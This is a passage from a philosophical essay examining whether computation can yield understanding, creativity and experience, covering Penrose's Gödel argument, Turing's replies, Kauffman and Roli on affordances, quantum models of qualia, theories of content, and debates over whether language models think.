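Chalmers considers this much better than the earlier arguments. He thinks the problem is the assumption in step 2 that we can be certain of our own soundness. To show this, he adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb, at the suggestion of Daryl McCullough. A thinker who is certain that her beliefs are consistent considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". She works out that if she believed the sentence, she would also believe that she believed it, which would contradict it. Since she is certain that she is consistent, she concludes that she doesn't believe it. But that is what the sentence means, so she now believes it, and her beliefs are inconsistent.

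The thinker needs only some arithmetic, ordinary logic and knowledge of what she believes. The reasoning doesn't assume she is a computer, so a non-computational mind would have the same problem. If certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction on its own, we can't blame the contradiction in Penrose's argument on the supposition that "I am F". Chalmers concludes that perhaps we are sound but cannot know it for certain.

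Penrose replies that a thinker can safely trust itself if it limits the subjects it judges. He imagines a being that claims only that particular computations never stop, and does so whenever the claim is true. The being can privately think that all its verdicts are correct. It never has to give a verdict on the troublesome sentence, because that sentence is not about whether a computation stops.

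This shows that trusting oneself need not lead to a contradiction. But Penrose's argument is itself a private reflection on which methods are sound and what follows if "I am F". Someone still has to state rules for such reflection that avoid paradox, and this requires notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability. Used without restriction, such notions produce contradictions like the one in "This sentence is false". Gödel hoped that resolving these paradoxes would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine.

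Logicians including Per Lindström and Stewart Shapiro have discussed the new argument, but none of the attempts described here to make it precise has given Penrose the result he needs. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructs a system called DTK with suitable notions of truth and provability. Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable in DTK, though neither half of it can be proved or disproved there, and Penrose's argument is invalid. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. Penrose's general strategy succeeds in one theory, but only because of what the paper calls a "pathological feature", which makes the resulting argument implausible.

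### Non-computable is not the same as felt

Even if Penrose is right that people can do something no algorithm can, that wouldn't explain why doing it should feel like anything. Turing described an *oracle machine*, a computer with an extra command that determines whether a given ordinary computation stops. It could do things no algorithm can, but its description gives us no reason to think it has experiences.

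Oracle machines also make Penrose's position harder to defend. Their computations can be numbered, and some never stop, so the diagonal argument applies to them as well. By Penrose's reasoning, human understanding must then surpass oracle machines, and even more powerful machines whose oracles answer questions about the first kind. Penrose accepts this and concludes that understanding is very mysterious. Chalmers argues more simply that if the argument applies to every kind of mind that anyone can describe precisely, the problem is probably the assumption that a mind can be certain of its own soundness, not computation.

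Chalmers distinguishes three questions: what it takes to simulate a person's physical behaviour, to evoke consciousness, and to explain consciousness. Penrose's argument concerns only simulation. A computer that can't simulate us might still be conscious in some simpler way, just as a dog can feel pain without being able to follow Gödel's proof. It may also be possible for a computer to simulate us and feel nothing.

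Penrose replies that scientists normally study what they can observe from outside, so they would suspect that any system with the outward effects of consciousness is conscious. He also hopes for a revolution in physics at least as large as the one that replaced Newton's account of gravity with Einstein's, after which the nature of experience may seem less puzzling. He looks for the non-computable process in the quantum behaviour of microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. Later quantum accounts of qualia are related to this idea. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to experience any more than computations should. Penrose acknowledges that he has argued for a non-computable ingredient only in understanding. It is his opinion that other aspects of consciousness, including qualia, also require non-computable physics, and Gödel's theorem does not directly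 support it.

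## The view that experience is the source of new possibilities

People doubted that machines could create anything long before Penrose appealed to Gödel's theorem. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that it could not originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols".

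Alan Turing answered both of them in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He pointed out that, by Jefferson's standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same is true of other people. In practice we judge other people by what they say. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine that writes sonnets why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine replying that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. He thought that if the machine kept giving answers like this, Jefferson would have to take it seriously. This is a good reply about what counts as evidence of thinking, but it doesn't show that a poem can be original without any feeling behind it.

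Turing told Lovelace's supporters that machines often surprised him, because he had not worked out everything that followed from his instructions. He expected them to reply that he had performed the creative act himself by noticing the surprise, and said that this led back to the argument about consciousness. Surprise is a weak test of creativity, since events that involve none, such as a burst pipe, can also surprise us. His better answer was to build machines that learn, and he recommended including a random element, as there is in evolution.

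In *Passion and Knowledge* (Diogenes, 1992), the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis denies that randomness would help. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cornelius Castoriadis*, he urged Western thought to embrace the reality of creativity. He says that imagination creates the axioms on which formal reasoning then works, and that nobody can formalize imagination. He argues that a computer cannot violate the rules that make it work unless someone has programmed this in as a further rule. It also has no passions, so it will never drop one subject for another because it is infatuated with a new idea.

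Castoriadis is right that a system's axioms don't come from proofs within that system. But a computer follows rules at more than one level, and it can break the rules at one level while following those at another. For example, a chess program with a bug can make an illegal move while the processor carries out every instruction correctly. Similarly, a poet can give up rhyme while her neurons still follow the laws of chemistry. It is harder to give a computer passion, which Castoriadis explains partly in terms of pleasure. However, he doesn't show that only felt pleasure could make a thinker change subject.

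### Uses that nobody can list

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli give a more detailed argument. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, begin with *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that an object makes possible for an animal. A screwdriver can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut or scrape putty off a window. Tied to a stick, it can spear a fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. Kauffman and Roli make three claims about such uses:

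- **Their number is indefinite.** Nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection in 1265, and we have no idea what people will do with one in the next thousand years.
- **They have no order.** Opening a tin does not come before or after wedging a door, as 3 comes before 4.
- **None of them follows from the others.** Someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight can't deduce from this that its corners will crack coconuts.

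Kauffman and Roli conclude that the uses of an object do not form a set. Two sets are identical only if they have the same members, and we can't say what all the uses of an object are. Without sets, we cannot define a space of possibilities, assign probabilities or write equations. A physicist can specify in advance every position that the balls on a billiard table might take. Kauffman and Roli argue that nobody can do this for evolution, because new uses keep changing which features of the world matter.

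The claim about sets is probably too strong. Nobody can say which books people will write in the next century, but if we fix an alphabet and a maximum length, all their texts already belong to a definite set. Kauffman and Roli mention a similar case, Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book of 410 pages. They point out that a book differs from a random string of letters in the meaning a reader gives it. This is a fair point about meaning, but a program could still produce the strings.

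### Whether a program could find them

Organisms find new uses for body parts without deducing them. In Kauffman and Roli's examples, feathers kept animals warm before they helped them fly, and the swim bladder of fish is thought to have evolved from a lung that took in water. Heritable variation produced slightly different bodies, and natural selection kept those that helped animals survive and reproduce. The animals may have had experiences, but a mutation could improve a feather without any animal imagining flight.

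A program can copy this procedure. Suppose a robot arm holds a screwdriver and can make six different movements. There are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible sequences of twenty movements. The program tries one at random, measures how far the lid of a paint tin has shifted, and then tries small variations on whatever worked best. The programmer has to specify the six movements but doesn't have to list any uses for the screwdriver. If the program levers the tin open, it will have found a use that its programmer may never have thought of.

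Kauffman and Roli object that we can't define "random" when we don't know all the possibilities. That is true of uses, but what vary at random are the program's movements and an organism's DNA, and we can list both the movements and the letters of DNA. A better objection is that the programmer decided in advance that an open tin would count as success, so the program found only a new way to reach a goal it had been given. In evolution, anything that helps an organism survive and reproduce counts as success. But a programmer could also score a robot only on how long it stays charged and undamaged, and leave it to find out what helps.

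In practice, no search could try every possibility. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. By Kauffman and Roli's figures for the number of particles, the age of the universe and the shortest unit of time, the universe would have made only about 10¹⁴⁰ proteins so far even if every particle had done nothing but make new ones. Evolution produced hearts without trying every possibility, because it could build on earlier steps that were already useful.

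So even though nobody can list the uses of a thing, a program might still find a new one. Kauffman and Roli nearly concede this in *What Is Consciousness?* (2021). They accept that variation and selection can find new uses without experience, but say that this is slow and that an organism acting in its world does it much faster. This reduces the claim about imagination to one about how quickly new uses can be found.

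Stored information might provide the speed instead. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a review of robotics research, proposes a robot that learns which actions go with which sensor readings and uses these associations to recognise what a new object is good for. The review assumes that such insights must be computable from memories, so it doesn't refute Kauffman and Roli. But they would have to explain why the robot could never be as quick as a person.

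### What quantum measurement is supposed to add

Kauffman and Roli connect uses to qualia in four steps:

1. Minds find new uses and no algorithm can, so minds are not algorithms.
2. No system that obeys only classical physics, the physics of billiard balls, can find them either.
3. So minds are partly quantum.
4. In quantum physics, a measurement turns one of several possibilities into a fact. Minds do this to possibilities that involve the brain and the world together. We experience the results as qualia, and this lets us see that the screwdriver could open the tin.

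The first step fails if a program can find uses that nobody has listed. Even if that step succeeds, *The World Is Not a Theorem* gives a reason to doubt that quantum physics would help. It groups quantum mechanics with the billiard table, because quantum mechanics also specifies all the possibilities in advance. A physicist who measures an electron's spin along some direction knows the two possible results and can calculate the odds of each. If the uses of a screwdriver can't be listed in advance, they are not possibilities of this kind. It is also unclear why a random measurement would tend to pick a *good* use.

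Kauffman and Roli rely on *Is Brain-Mind Quantum?* (2021) for evidence that minds are quantum. Kauffman wrote it with Dean Radin, a researcher best known for his work in parapsychology. Even conclusive evidence of quantum effects in the mind would not show that these effects help people invent things.

Kauffman and Roli also use "semantic" in a way that doesn't require experience. They say the meaning of an adaptation is "I get to exist", which is as true of a protein in a bacterium as of an elephant's trunk. *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* criticises them for attributing informational content to these adaptations at all. The criticism comes from *enactivism*, which explains cognition by how an organism interacts with its surroundings. On either view, something can be useful to an organism without any felt meaning.

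### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm can fully capture *relevance realization*, the process by which an organism picks out what is relevant to it. An algorithm operates in a "small world", in which somebody has already defined the problem, as the rules of chess define the board, the pieces and the goal. Organisms live in a "large world", in which indefinitely many things might matter, so an animal has to work out which features are relevant before it can solve a problem.

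Part of their argument is a regress. If we treat the choice of relevant features as a search problem, we must first decide where to search. That is another decision about relevance, which needs its own search, and so on. They add that relevant features have nothing in common that a general rule could detect. For example, the smell of a rabbit is relevant to a hungry fox but not to the same fox when dogs are chasing it.

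The regress shows that no creature can choose all of its own starting points. It can still inherit one, and Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that evolution can build an organism to classify things as beneficial or harmful. A program can get one from its programmer or its training. Jaeger and colleagues reply that the program's goals then come from outside, whereas an organism's goals come from its need to keep itself alive. This difference may be important, but it concerns where goals come from. A guide dog gets many of its goals from a trainer and is still very good at noticing which obstacles matter.

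*Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the theory of relevance realization into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. Jaeger and colleagues can accept this, because they grant that programs can partly imitate the process. But the better the imitation, the less an animal's success at picking out what matters is evidence that the animal is not running an algorithm.

Jaeger and colleagues' case against algorithms doesn't support the imagination claim, even if it works. They find relevance realization in every organism, including bacteria. They insist that it requires no awareness, and compare it to natural selection. On their account, consciousness develops out of relevance realization, so it can't be what makes relevance realization possible. Someone who accepts their argument might therefore accept the exclusion claim and reject the imagination claim.

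### Faggin's two conversions

Federico Faggin, a physicist who led the design of the first commercial microprocessor, gives experience a much larger role. In the account of his view published by the online magazine Meer, consciousness converts signals into qualia (*perception*) and qualia into meaning (*comprehension*). A digital camera has a pattern of voltages across millions of pixels but no sensation of colour, so it doesn't perceive in this sense. Computers only handle symbols. According to Meer's *The nature of consciousness*, they may have more "mechanical intelligence" than we do but will never have human intelligence, which depends on non-algorithmic properties of consciousness.

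Faggin argues that if consciousness came from complex information processing, we should already be able to build a robot with a primitive form of it. This doesn't follow, because we can be unable to build something even when we are right about how it works. People knew for centuries that birds fly by pushing against the air before anyone built an aeroplane.

Faggin's description of discovery also raises a problem for the claim about imagination. He says that a new understanding arrives with an "Aha!", which marks a creative and unpredictable moment, but also that the process behind it is unconscious and its result comes unannounced. If so, we experience the discovery but not the work that produced it. Faggin could reply that a conscious desire to know guides the process. That would make experience one of the causes of invention, but it would not show that invention is impossible without it.

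### An experience that nobody can copy

In *Hard Problem and Free Will*, D'Ariano and Faggin (2020) develop a physical model of this kind of view. They propose that consciousness is a system's experience of its own information, and that nobody can share an experience even in principle. People can share ordinary, or *classical*, information because they can read and copy it without disturbing it. They therefore infer that an experience must consist of another kind of information, which they propose is quantum information.

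The unit of quantum information is the *qubit*, such as the spin of an electron. The spin can point in any direction, so describing it exactly may take infinitely many digits. But measuring it along the vertical gives only "up" or "down" and leaves the spin pointing that way, whatever its direction was before. So nobody can discover the exact state of a single unknown qubit, and a theorem of quantum physics rules out copying it. Under *Holevo's bound*, *n* qubits yield at most *n* classical bits, or answers to *n* yes-or-no questions. Fully describing ten qubits generally takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 numbers, but measuring the qubits yields at most ten bits.

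In the model, experience is quantum but long-term memory is classical, so most of an experience is lost when we store it. D'Ariano and Faggin measure the loss by *fidelity*, which is 1 if the recalled state is identical to the original and 0 if the two are completely different. If the system has *d* dimensions and can prepare the same state *M* times, the best average fidelity is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *d*). With a single preparation, this is 2/3 for one qubit, where *d* is 2, but only about 0.002 for ten qubits, where *d* is 1,024. In the model, paying attention means preparing the state more times, which raises the fidelity. They suggest that experimenters could use the formula to estimate the size of the system involved in consciousness.

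D'Ariano and Faggin also use the model to account for novelty. In their illustration, red and green make yellow, and up and down make right. But a quantum state that combines "red and pointing up" with "green and pointing down" is not a yellow arrow pointing right, because its colour and direction are *entangled*, which means that neither has a definite state of its own. They propose that entangled states are completely new qualia, and that thoughts and emotions are built up in this way. They warn readers not to take the colours and arrows literally. They identify free will with the outcomes of quantum processes, which no outside observer could predict with certainty.

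Being private does not give a state meaning. An electron can have a spin that nobody can copy, but the direction of the spin isn't about anything. D'Ariano and Faggin could say that the electron has some very simple experience, because they think experience is a basic feature of information. But they would still have to explain why one private state is about tomatoes and another is about taxes, and the privacy of the states does not explain this.

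The inference from privacy to quantum information is also doubtful. Jackson's Mary could have complete information about someone else's brain without sharing that person's experience of red. If having the information is different from having the experience, an experience could be private even if all the information in the brain were classical and anyone could copy it.

The model also does not explain creative power. Quantum theory's state space for a system already includes every entangled state the system can have, and for a few qubits an ordinary computer can calculate any of them. Random outcomes provide variation, but so does tossing a coin, and something still has to select the good results. Holevo's bound adds a further difficulty. Before anyone else can follow an inventor's new rule, it has to leave her experience as a finite string of bits, and some program could print the same string.

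### Changing the rules

Some of these disagreements depend on what counts as new. Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), and later work, distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as poets do when they invent an image.
- *Exploratory* creativity finds new things that the existing rules already allow, such as a new opening in chess.
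- *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they gave up Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and developed new geometries.

The claim about imagination concerns the third kind of novelty, in which new rules arise that no existing rule would have produced. Someone who holds this claim can admit that a program sometimes produces new and valuable results by combining words at random or searching through chess openings.

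But changing a rule is easy. In the system of Ks and Ms, each step replaces two neighbouring letters with one. There are four possible pairs and two possible replacements for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rulebooks. A program can list all sixteen and discard those in which the order of the steps can affect the final letter. It only needs to test rows of three letters, because any rulebook that fails on a longer row also fails on one of these. Eight rulebooks survive. One of them differs from the original only in replacing a pair of Ks with K instead of M, so the final letter is K whenever the row contains at least one K. We could use the original rules to find out whether a total was odd, and a caretaker could use the new ones to find out whether any alarm in a building has gone off, although nobody designed them for that.

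A defender of the imagination claim will correctly say that the program only explored a larger space that someone had laid out for it. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins has argued that transformational creativity can in general be described as exploration at a higher level. But if a program searches through everything that can be written in an ordinary programming language, the larger space includes every computable system of rules.

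To show that programs can't achieve transformation, the defender could argue that people invent rules outside even this space. That would require something like Penrose's claim that understanding is not computable. Alternatively, she could say that producing new rules is easy, but that experience is needed to tell which ones are worth keeping. This is closer to Jefferson's view, since he wanted the machine to write its sonnet because of something it felt. But useful changes can be kept without any experience of their value, as when natural selection preserved feathers that helped animals fly. The defender therefore needs to identify a value other than usefulness, such as the beauty of a proof, and give a reason to think that only a being with experiences could recognise it.

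## Two ways to allow understanding in a formal system

Someone who thinks a formal system could understand merely by running a program has two ways to resist the exclusion claim. She can argue that meaning doesn't depend on experience, or she can accept that it does and argue that the right program would produce experience too.

### What makes a thought about cows

Most theories of content don't mention experience. Suppose a farmer has a brain state, COW, that becomes active when she sees or thinks about a cow. These theories are meant to explain why COW is about cows and not something else.

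On *causal* theories, COW is about cows because cows reliably activate it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a version by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A state carries the information that a cow is present only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability that a cow is present is 1 whenever the state is active. Causal theories must also allow for mistakes. On a foggy evening a horse might activate COW, and if COW is about anything that activates it, the farmer is correctly thinking "cow or foggy horse". Dretske answered that COW's content depends on what it indicated while she was learning the concept, when somebody was showing her cows in good light. Fodor pointed instead to an asymmetry. Horses activate COW only because cows do, but cows would activate it even if no horse ever had.

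*Teleological* theories add a function. A heart both thumps and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. Similarly, COW's function is to respond to cows, because responding to cows made it useful while the farmer was learning. When a horse in fog activates COW, it fails to perform that function. One objection comes from Donald Davidson, who imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact copy of a person. A copy of the farmer could milk a cow straight away, but she would have no past and so, on a teleological theory, no thoughts about cows. Ruth Millikan, a leading teleological theorist, accepts this conclusion. Anyone who thinks experience fixes content will find the conclusion hard to believe, because the copy presumably has the farmer's experiences.

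On *conceptual role* theories, COW gets its content from its place in the farmer's reasoning. She infers "that's an animal" from "that's a cow", and "that's a cow" from "it has an udder and it's mooing". The approach works well for "if" and "or", which don't stand for objects. But a vet draws conclusions about cows' stomachs that a toddler doesn't, so on this view their concepts would differ, and we would like to say that they sometimes share a thought. Another problem is that one pattern of moves can fit different subjects, as the system of Ks and Ms fitted both odd numbers and light switches. A theorist can reply that a concept with thousands of connections fits far fewer subjects than a letter with two or three, and that causal links can exclude the rest.

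*Interpretationists*, including Davidson and Daniel Dennett, start from the whole person. The farmer believes there is a cow in the lane if attributing this belief to her, along with many others, makes the best sense of what she says and does. If she walks up to a horse in the fog with a milking pail and then laughs at herself, the best interpretation is that she took it for a cow. Nobody has to carry out the interpretation, so her belief doesn't derive from an interpreter's experience, as unconscious states do on Kriegel's view. Interpretationism has trouble with behaviour that has the wrong kind of cause. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. It could chat about cows for an hour but, like a phrasebook, it seems to have no thoughts about them. Interpretationists can exclude the machine by requiring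 the right sort of internal process as well as the right behaviour.

The theories are more convincing together. COW might be about cows because the farmer learned it in response to cows, reasons with it as people reason about cows, and acts on it accordingly. A program could then have a state like COW if it had the right history and connections, whether or not it felt anything.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models already satisfy the main conditions in such theories. One of their examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on Othello moves. The researchers used *probes*, small separate programs that try to read facts off a model's internal activity, to judge whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein also count training as a kind of selection. Training rewards a model for predicting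 the word "cow" and not for finding cows, so a critic may doubt that it selects for representing the world. A reasonable answer is that representing the world is a good way to predict what people will write about it. But they concentrate on theories that explain representation by physical processes and set aside those that derive it from basic felt qualities, so we can't use their survey to decide which kind of theory is true.

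### Whether content has to matter to anyone

All of these theories are open to Masi's objection that causal and biological theories leave out felt significance. COW could have the right causes, function and role without cows meaning anything *to* the farmer.

One reply is that a thought's content doesn't depend on whether the thought matters to the thinker. When a cow gets out, the farmer and a passing cyclist may both think "a cow has got out". The farmer is alarmed and the cyclist doesn't care, but he understands the thought as well as she does. If the objector means that a thought must make a difference to the thinker's goals, the theories can include this too, because the farmer will lose money if she mistakes a horse for a cow at an auction.

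The objector may reply that by "mattering" he meant that the farmer is aware of what her thought is about. A theorist can answer that this awareness is access consciousness, meaning that the farmer can report the thought, reason with it and act on it. The objection still holds only if the awareness has to be felt, and showing that requires other arguments, such as Horgan and Tienson's about phenomenal duplicates or Bourget's about Tara and the sun.

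### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers's argument for pure thinkers looks like another case for thought without experience. He counts any input from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representation as sensing, and a pure thinker has never had any of them. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a "floating man" who comes into existence fully grown in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he can't feel them. Avicenna thought that this man would still affirm his own existence. As Chalmers notes, the man is an imperfect example of a pure thinker because he has senses that he isn't using.

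Chalmers argues that pure thinkers are possible in three steps:

1. We can conceive, at least at first sight, of a being that has never sensed anything and proves theorems about prime numbers.
2. What we can conceive of in this way is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise.
3. The reasons people have offered are not good enough.

One such reason would be a discovery about the hidden nature of thinking, such as that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. Chalmers thinks the evidence supports this for some concepts, such as *red*, but not for *two*. He thinks people who claim that all thought depends on the environment, on tools or on the body similarly extend a good argument about some thoughts to all of them.

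A pure thinker could think "I exist" and have concepts such as *cause*, *law* and *part*. It could wonder whether anything outside it causes its thoughts, and if it could introspect, it might develop a small science of its own thinking. But it would understand the outside world mainly as a structure of quantities and laws. Chalmers accepts that it could not fully possess concepts of sensory qualities, of bodily actions such as dancing, or of space as we perceive it. It could not think about an object as "that one over there". It also could not have the concept of a particular person it had no connection with, such as Barack Obama, or of many natural kinds, such as water. By the same reasoning, it could not have our concept of a cow, though it might form a description that happened to fit cows.

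Language would remove some of these limits. A "pure thinker/talker" can exchange text with other speakers but has no other senses. It could learn the concept of Obama from what others wrote about him, as most of us did, and presumably the concept of a cow too. But it still wouldn't fully understand what people mean by the colour of a cow.

However, Chalmers takes pure thinkers to be conscious even though they lack senses. He thinks they have experiences of thinking and reasoning, so the meaning claim could be true of all of them. He notes that his conclusion is also consistent with the view that all experience is sensory, provided that a being with no experience can think, but he doesn't argue that such a being can.

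Someone might try to use his method to show this, since a thinker without any experience also seems conceivable at first. A supporter of the meaning claim would reply that experience is the hidden nature of thinking. Chalmers's examples don't refute this reply, because they show only that thinking may not need the senses.

### Whether language models think

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend full mentality in existing systems. According to their "Whole Hog Thesis", ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. Their argument has two premises:

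1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If you ask for the capital of France, it understands you and tells you that it is Paris.
2. Mental features come in networks. Anything that answers questions performs actions, anything that acts has intentions, anything with intentions has goals, and anything that chooses actions and answers to suit its goals can reason.

Cappelen and Dever treat the first premise as a simple observation. They see no reason to approach language models differently from other people, whose minds we recognize without examining their neurons or settling on a theory of mind. Some critics answer that a model is "just" autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that a van Gogh consists of pigments in oil, but nobody infers that it is *just* pigments in oil.

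Cappelen and Dever describe the links in the second premise as reasonable inferences, not as matters of definition. Even good inferences become less reliable when chained together. If each of the four links from answering to reasoning were 95 per cent reliable and failed independently, all four would hold only about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Cappelen and Dever can reply that the features support one another, so the links don't fail independently.

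The complaint that we learned these links from human beings is harder to answer. In people, understanding goes with experience, just as actions go with intentions. A supporter of the meaning claim can add this link to the network and conclude that ChatGPT either has experiences or doesn't understand the question about France. Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave consciousness out of their book because they consider the topic too hard, doubt that the word picks out a single thing, and think we can study beliefs and plans without it. That is a sensible way to limit a book, but they don't answer this objection as a result.

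Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the other direction. They hold that a model's sentences have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intention, and that it can't plausibly have them. Both pairs agree that intentions are important, but they disagree about whether it is safer to start from the model's apparent answers or from doubts about its intentions.

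Stoljar and Zhang appeal to rationality. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue roughly as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The premises don't contradict each other, because both are true if ChatGPT doesn't think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain in *How LLMs Might Think* that "rational" here means making mostly correct inferences, ones whose premises support their conclusions. The case for the second premise is that a model's evidence consists of patterns in text. If it inferred "cows give milk" from "the word 'milk' often follows the word 'cow'", it would be confusing a word with an animal. That seems too harsh, because people who write about cows usually know something about them, so the pattern is some evidence about cows. But the model would need to take this fact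 about writers into account.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. A maths teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a pupil's homework concludes that the pupil inferred badly, not that he didn't infer. So a model that infers badly is still inferring, and therefore thinking. They are right about ordinary mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang had in mind a supposed thinker that *never* responds correctly to its evidence. If no line of the homework had anything to do with the line before, the teacher might wonder whether the pupil had made any inferences at all.

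Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think, they do so only by association, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. They distinguish association from inference by what it takes to break the connection. Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and are sick. The smell may still make you feel ill after you learn that somebody had poisoned that particular plate. Reasons don't remove the association, but it may fade if you meet the smell repeatedly without being sick (*extinction*) or if the smell is paired with something pleasant (*counterconditioning*). But you can give up an inference as soon as someone shows you it is wrong.

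They argue that training changes a model only in the first way. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will gradually stop doing so if it trains on ordinary text, which resembles extinction. Low ratings from human evaluators can stop a model from calling questions stupid, which resembles counterconditioning.

Conversation is the difficult case for the claim that a model is insensitive to reasons. A model given the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9, so it seems to have responded to evidence. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, the stored numbers that hold what it has learned. They think its beliefs, if it has any, must be stored there, so nothing you tell it can become a belief and give it a reason. But they also count momentary judgements as thoughts, and a model could make a judgement in its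 temporary activity. A person with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change his mind, even if he forgets it ten minutes later. So the fact that the weights stay fixed doesn't show that the model is insensitive to reasons.

Neither side in this exchange needs to take a position on experience. Gottlieb and colleagues simply assume that thinking can be unconscious.

### Meaning as structure

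*Understanding without Consciousness*, by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, argues directly against the claim that qualia are a source of meaning. It distinguishes *structural meaning*, the relations among concepts, from *phenomenal access*, the experience of that meaning. On this view, consciousness affects how we access meaning but doesn't create it. When Mary first sees red, she gains a new way of accessing something she already understood.

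Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi's main example is the mathematical concept of a group, which came from the conscious work of mathematicians such as Évariste Galois. Their definition had consequences that nobody had yet thought of. Similarly, language models learned from text that conscious people wrote, but can now produce meaningful sentences that nobody has written before. They conclude that a model genuinely understands if it responds to relations of meaning, for example when it translates an unpublished poem.

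The example of groups shows that a concept can have consequences nobody is aware of, but not that something without awareness can understand the concept. A definition printed in a textbook has the same consequences, and the textbook doesn't understand any of them. The argument therefore depends on how models respond to meaning. Bourget could accept that they respond very well and still deny that they grasp anything. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi accept that people could reserve the word "understanding" for conscious beings, although they think it better to revise the concept. They reply that once we treat meaning as structural, no test separates real competence from a simulation of it. But their opponents don't treat meaning that way.

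They also appeal to word frequencies, which fit the Bose-Einstein distribution in both human texts and those of language models. This formula from quantum physics describes how particles of a certain kind spread over energy levels. They admit that the output of a program that pasted together old texts would fit it too, and that their thesis doesn't depend on the fit. The comparison is more useful against D'Ariano and Faggin, because if quantum mathematics can describe the organisation of meaning whether or not anyone experiences it, its success is not evidence that quantum states are experiences.

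### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The other way to defend formal systems is to grant that understanding requires experience and argue that a program could provide that experience. Chalmers developed his argument about replacing neurons with chips in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). The chips send your muscles the same signals as the neurons did, so your behaviour doesn't change. If the finished silicon brain had no experience, your experience would have to disappear during the operation, either suddenly or gradually.

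If your experience disappears suddenly, one chip among billions makes the difference between a full conscious life and none, which is hard to believe. If it fades, there is a stage at which you have only faint experiences. When you watch basketball at that stage, the players' bright red shirts look pale pink to you, but you still say they are bright red and seem to believe it. Some people with brain damage do make mistakes like this, and a few insist that they can see when they are blind. But their brains handle information abnormally, while yours handles it just as it did before. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that someone who reasons perfectly well could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that your experience would not fade.

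The silicon brain might instead have different experiences, such as blue where you used to see red. If the operation were divided into ten equal stages, at least one would have to make a noticeable difference to your experience, because ten practically unnoticeable changes could not add up to the difference between red and blue. Surgeons now install the neurons and the chips for that stage side by side, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch changes the colours you see, but you notice nothing because the rest of your brain receives the same signals either way. Chalmers finds this implausible too and infers that two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences.

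However, a set of chips connected like neurons is not yet a program. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers extends the argument by imagining a tiny demon in place of each neuron. One demon then takes over a neighbour's job and keeps track of both neurons on slips of paper. The mergers continue until a single demon runs around the skull updating all the slips, much like the man in the Chinese Room. If experience survives every merger, running the right program is enough for experience. The argument assumes that an algorithm can reproduce what neurons do, which Penrose denies, and that nothing important changes when one demon does the work of billions.

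### What chips might leave out

Searle discussed the same operation in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and thought it could end in several ways. Your mental life might continue, or you might remain conscious but lose control of your body. In a third case, your experience shrinks while your behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object, you want to shout that you are going blind, and you hear your own voice saying that you see something red. Chalmers objects that a new thought such as "I'm going blind" would require a change in how your brain works, and the chips have kept that the same. Searle could answer that thoughts depend on what the brain is made of as well as on its signals. But the thought experiment was supposed to test whether they do, so neither side can assume the answer.

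In Searle's view, consciousness is a biological process, like digestion, and a computer can simulate digestion without digesting anything. His opponents reply that some simulations produce the real thing. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 really adds them. We can't use either comparison until we know whether experience is more like digestion or addition.

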